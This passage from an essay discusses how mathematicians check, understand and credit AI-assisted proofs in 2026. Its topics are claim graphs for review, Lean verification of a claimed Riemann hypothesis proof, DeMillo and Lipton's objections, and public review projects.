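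A translator can also leave the question open by writing the identity with "nₑ exists" as an explicit assumption, which makes the Lean theorem correct in either case. In a claim graph, the existence of nₑ would then be a separate, unproved claim, and the textbook's remark about r would depend on it.

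## Can people audit and understand the result?

Faster computers can check formal proofs sooner, but they don't reduce the time people need to judge whether the statement is right, learn why the theorem is true and work out what else the method can do. More than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts have no formal proof, so mathematicians have to check those arguments by reading them. If each of the 722 manuscripts took a specialist two weeks, the whole release would take about 28 years of work.

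Ma argues that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time, which kept out a lot of unreliable work before any reviewer saw it. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers correspondingly easier to check. Ma calls the resulting build-up of plausible but unreliable work in the literature *epistemic pollution*. Better AI reviewers would help, but Ma doubts they would be enough, because careless authors can go on using unreliable systems for as long as plausible papers bring rewards.

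### Reviewing one claim at a time

Ma proposes publishing a graph of the argument alongside the paper. People would read the paper for the story and use the graph for checking. One reviewer could look up the source behind a single claim while another looked for a counterexample to a lemma, and neither would have to reconstruct the whole argument first. Each claim would also have a status, so anyone could see which ones still lacked support.

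Ma built a prototype that adapts Lean blueprints to research in any field. Its nodes can be claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions or questions. A reviewer who doubts a claim attaches a "risk" node to it, and the author either answers the objection or changes the claim's status. A "synthesis" node joins premises that support a conclusion only together. About a dozen automatic rules flag suspicious patterns, such as a claim marked as supported with nothing supporting it.

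A graph can follow these rules even if the support is weak. An author can hide the hardest step inside one large node, and a dishonest author can invent a plausible graph, just as they could invent a plausible paper. Ma made a graph of the proposal's argument as an illustration, but has not tested whether such graphs save reviewers time or help them find errors.

A case from outside the prototype suggests how they might. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist with no career in mathematics, describes submitting a 60-page proof to a journal. The proof claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) The reviewer thought the proof probably contained an error but did not look for it, and suggested using AI agents to formalize the proof in Lean.

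Lean accepted many of the steps, but the last one needed a claim that the manuscript had never proved. The manuscript contained an argument that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the proof needed them never to take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals the square number 1. Anyone continuing the work can now start from the missing claim instead of from page one. This saves later readers work but took the author months, which is the trade-off that Ma proposes.

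### A theorem proved before anyone had read the proof

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge therefore published only the Lean code and a four-page note, in which he explains that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

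Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. Without any journal taking part, the Lean and Mathlib communities then certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that both the formal statement and the proof were correct.

Fukui separates five questions that an editor implicitly asks a referee. By the end of November, the Riemann proof stood like this:

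| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Yes, several kernels accepted it |
| Does it prove the intended statement? | Yes, it proves the version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib |
| Does the result matter? | Yes, and nobody needed a referee to say so |
| Can other mathematicians follow and use the argument? | Only parts of it |
| Who deserves the credit? | Unsettled |

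Two other AI-assisted results, both about fluids, came out on the same day. One proves that the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity can break down, and the other proves the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the three proofs by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof comes first because it has a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes proof comes second, with a paper that has a clear strategy but needs a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof comes last. All three have Lean formalizations, so the existence of a formal proof is little indication of how well anyone understands the argument.

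### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere. They were criticizing formal program verification, which tries to prove that software does what it should. According to the summary in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), they argued that such proofs are too long and mechanical for people to read, so they never go through this social process.

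In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's October release. They object that formal definitions may be wrong, that the checking software needs checking too, and that an unreadable proof is of little use even if correct.

Their example of a bad *specification* is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler took for granted that solids had no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to state the condition properly. An AI system that writes its own definitions can make the same kind of mistake and then prove a theorem about the wrong objects.

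An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis nearly had this kind of problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one, and that version did not exclude the point. Fukui recounts that if the assigned value had been 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Experts showed that the value is about −0.98, and Mathlib's statement now excludes the point anyway. This work predates Alpöge's proof, and two independent tools later confirmed that he had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

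The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also connected the result to equivalent statements that don't mention zeros at all. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, says that the divisors of any positive whole number n add up to at most

H + e^H × log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the bound is about 12.8. A reader can understand this inequality without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

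Most research papers have no statement that experts vetted in advance. Tools can reduce the number of definitions someone has to read, but someone still has to read the rest. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* explains that a machine can check whether a formal statement matches an informal question only if the question is formalized first, and then someone has to check that formalization. The process can end only when a person judges that some formal statement means the same thing as the informal question. DeMillo and Lipton are right about this, but it is a reason to check definitions carefully rather than to ignore the proofs built on them.

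The *regress* objection is that a person who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton add that one false statement in a shared library could invalidate everything that depends on it, because a contradiction proves anything. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by x gives 0 = x, so every number is 0.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts as a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October had Lean code. They say nanoda failed to catch the false Collatz disproof because it shared a flaw with Lean's kernel, but nanoda had a separate bug. The lean4lean kernel did share the flaw and would have been a better example.

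For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers written in different programming languages, including the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. The checkers themselves still need checking, just as a human referee can only be checked by another referee, but a mistake would now have to get past every one of these programs.

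Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but in his essay Proofs and Prompts he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Anyone can rerun Lean, which makes it a more trustworthy authority than an expert's opinion. But most mathematicians will never rerun 17 million lines, and doing so would confirm the result without explaining why it is true.

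Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries and fails to picture a third point becomes convinced of the claim by trying to refute it. Reading that a kernel has accepted a proof doesn't give a person that experience.

In their objection about utility, DeMillo and Lipton suppose that the definitions and software are perfect. They value a proof for the ideas others can take from it, and argue that a manuscript has effectively zero utility if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. They also see little gain in turning a conjecture into a theorem, since results of the form "if the conjecture holds, then…" are valid whether or not the conjecture is proved.

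This goes too far, because mathematicians can use results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis without understanding why the hypothesis is true. For example, the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than (√x × log x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upward. At x = 10,000 this allows an error of about 37, and the actual error is 17 (the estimate is 1,246 and the true count is 1,229). Schoenfeld's conditional theorem would have remained valid if the hypothesis had been false, but nobody could have used it to learn anything about primes. The November proof of the hypothesis makes the bound unconditional.

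People rely on other things they can't explain. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that a neural network can beat a chess grandmaster even though nobody can say what insight it uses. Mathematicians also disagree about what they want from a proof. Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and reliability in support of science, and a formal proof serves both well.

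The objection is stronger for method. Nobody can adapt the Riemann proof to another problem without understanding it. DeMillo and Lipton mention that Erdős and Selberg won great admiration for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others first proved it. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and had been using it all that time, so they wanted the new proof for its ideas.

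Fukui thinks the 1979 argument was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead. Dozens of people helped check the Riemann proof and published logs that let others repeat the checks. Traditional review doesn't always produce agreement either. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about sums of whole numbers, passed peer review and appeared in a journal in 2021, but most mathematicians still don't accept it.

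A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Reading the Riemann proof

Explanations of Alpöge's proof began to appear almost at once. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen unproved hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. The Lean code shows that the theorem is true, so these gaps are what the guide has yet to explain.

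On 25 November a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof with a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original. Several kernels had accepted it by the next day. Fukui quotes a statement in its repository that no mathematician had read it through.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an online atlas with a blueprint graph. It divides the argument into fourteen components and links each step to the Lean source. In outline:

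1. Arithmetic gives an upper bound for certain sums over primes, at every point of arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
2. Analysis shows that this bound rules out any zero with real part greater than ½.
3. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each remaining zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would therefore come with one at 0.6, which the previous step has ruled out, so only ½ is left.

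The kernel has separately checked that the bound implies the theorem, with the bound as an explicit assumption. The graph therefore lets a reader trust the last two steps and concentrate on the first, where the difficulty lies. It doesn't explain how the arithmetic produces the bound, an argument that draws on several large areas of modern number theory.

A much coarser map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, draws each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle. The classifier that sorts the files into areas of mathematics matches a language model's labels only about half the time, so the map is better for exploring the code than for learning the argument.

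People are also working through the proof together. On 24 November three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, a large public collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge nearly overfilled the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release won't attract the attention that a famous theorem gets within weeks.

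### Public review and credit

Several projects try to organize the work for less famous results. Palomar, a registry of mathematics verified in Lean, opened for submissions in August 2026. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that the registry is meant to help readers who don't know Lean and can't easily check what a project proves.

Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invite anyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's write-ups, which can be hard to understand or lack citations. They are also recruiting reviewers by subject.

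*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public repository for proofs that may have no Lean code, where people can report gaps, propose corrections, point out that a result is already known or explain its central idea. Failed attempts would stay visible so that other groups don't repeat them. Trombetti has submitted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook without checking every detail, partly to see what readers would find.

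The site is also an experiment in recording credit. One person may prompt the AI system that produces a proof, another may spend days finding and repairing a gap, and someone else may turn fifty pages into five that people can learn from. Trombetti thinks these contributions deserve separate recognition, since the usual list of authors doesn't distinguish them.

The Ansätze platform records checks in more detail, but its record of where a file came from doesn't establish who deserves credit for the idea.

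Deciding who deserves credit can be hard even when everyone is open about what happened. Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of his argument, one of its most surprising choices. Claude can't hold a job or win a prize, Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand the surrounding mathematics, and the people who eventually explain the proof won't have discovered it. OpenAI's papers name only the company as author. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls them "atrociously written" and says they violate the community's expectations about attribution. He would rather mathematicians change how they hire, publish and train students, where they have more control than they do over AI companies.

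Sanderson (2026) proposes one such change in *If math is more than proof*. Universities and journals have long rewarded proofs of open problems partly as a sign of understanding. Sanderson argues that if a machine can produce the proof without the understanding, a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of credit that a proof used to.

DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. Skeptics would again be able to question a person. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance wouldn't certify the theorem, but a company that presented bad work would damage its reputation. This approach would work for only a few results at a time, which DeMillo and Lipton would probably consider an advantage.

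### Do claim graphs help reviewers?

The case for claim graphs depends on whether people with a graph find more errors, or find them faster, than people with only a paper. Ma and Park each propose ways to measure this, but neither reports results.

Park would give reviewers a fixed amount of time, count the real defects they find and resolve and the false alarms they raise, and measure the effort they spend. Independent judges would decide which defects are real. One group would get suggestions drawn from dependency records and from theorems that earlier proofs tend to use together. Other groups would get no help, suggestions based on similar statements, or suggestions based only on how often people use a theorem. The comparisons are needed because any list of places to look might help a reviewer, even if it didn't come from a graph.

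Ma also wants to measure how long a graph takes to build. If an author spends 20 hours on a graph that saves each reader 2 hours, it takes ten readers to make up for the author's time. The graph would be well worth building for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many people would check, but not for a paper that only two referees will ever check closely. If a machine builds the graph, the author spends less time, but reviewers may then have to spend time checking the graph.

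To test whether reviewers understand a proof, someone could ask them to explain the main idea, say which assumption it depends on, or adapt the method to a new problem. Counting defects would not show this. A group of reviewers might together approve every node of a graph even if none of them could do these tasks.
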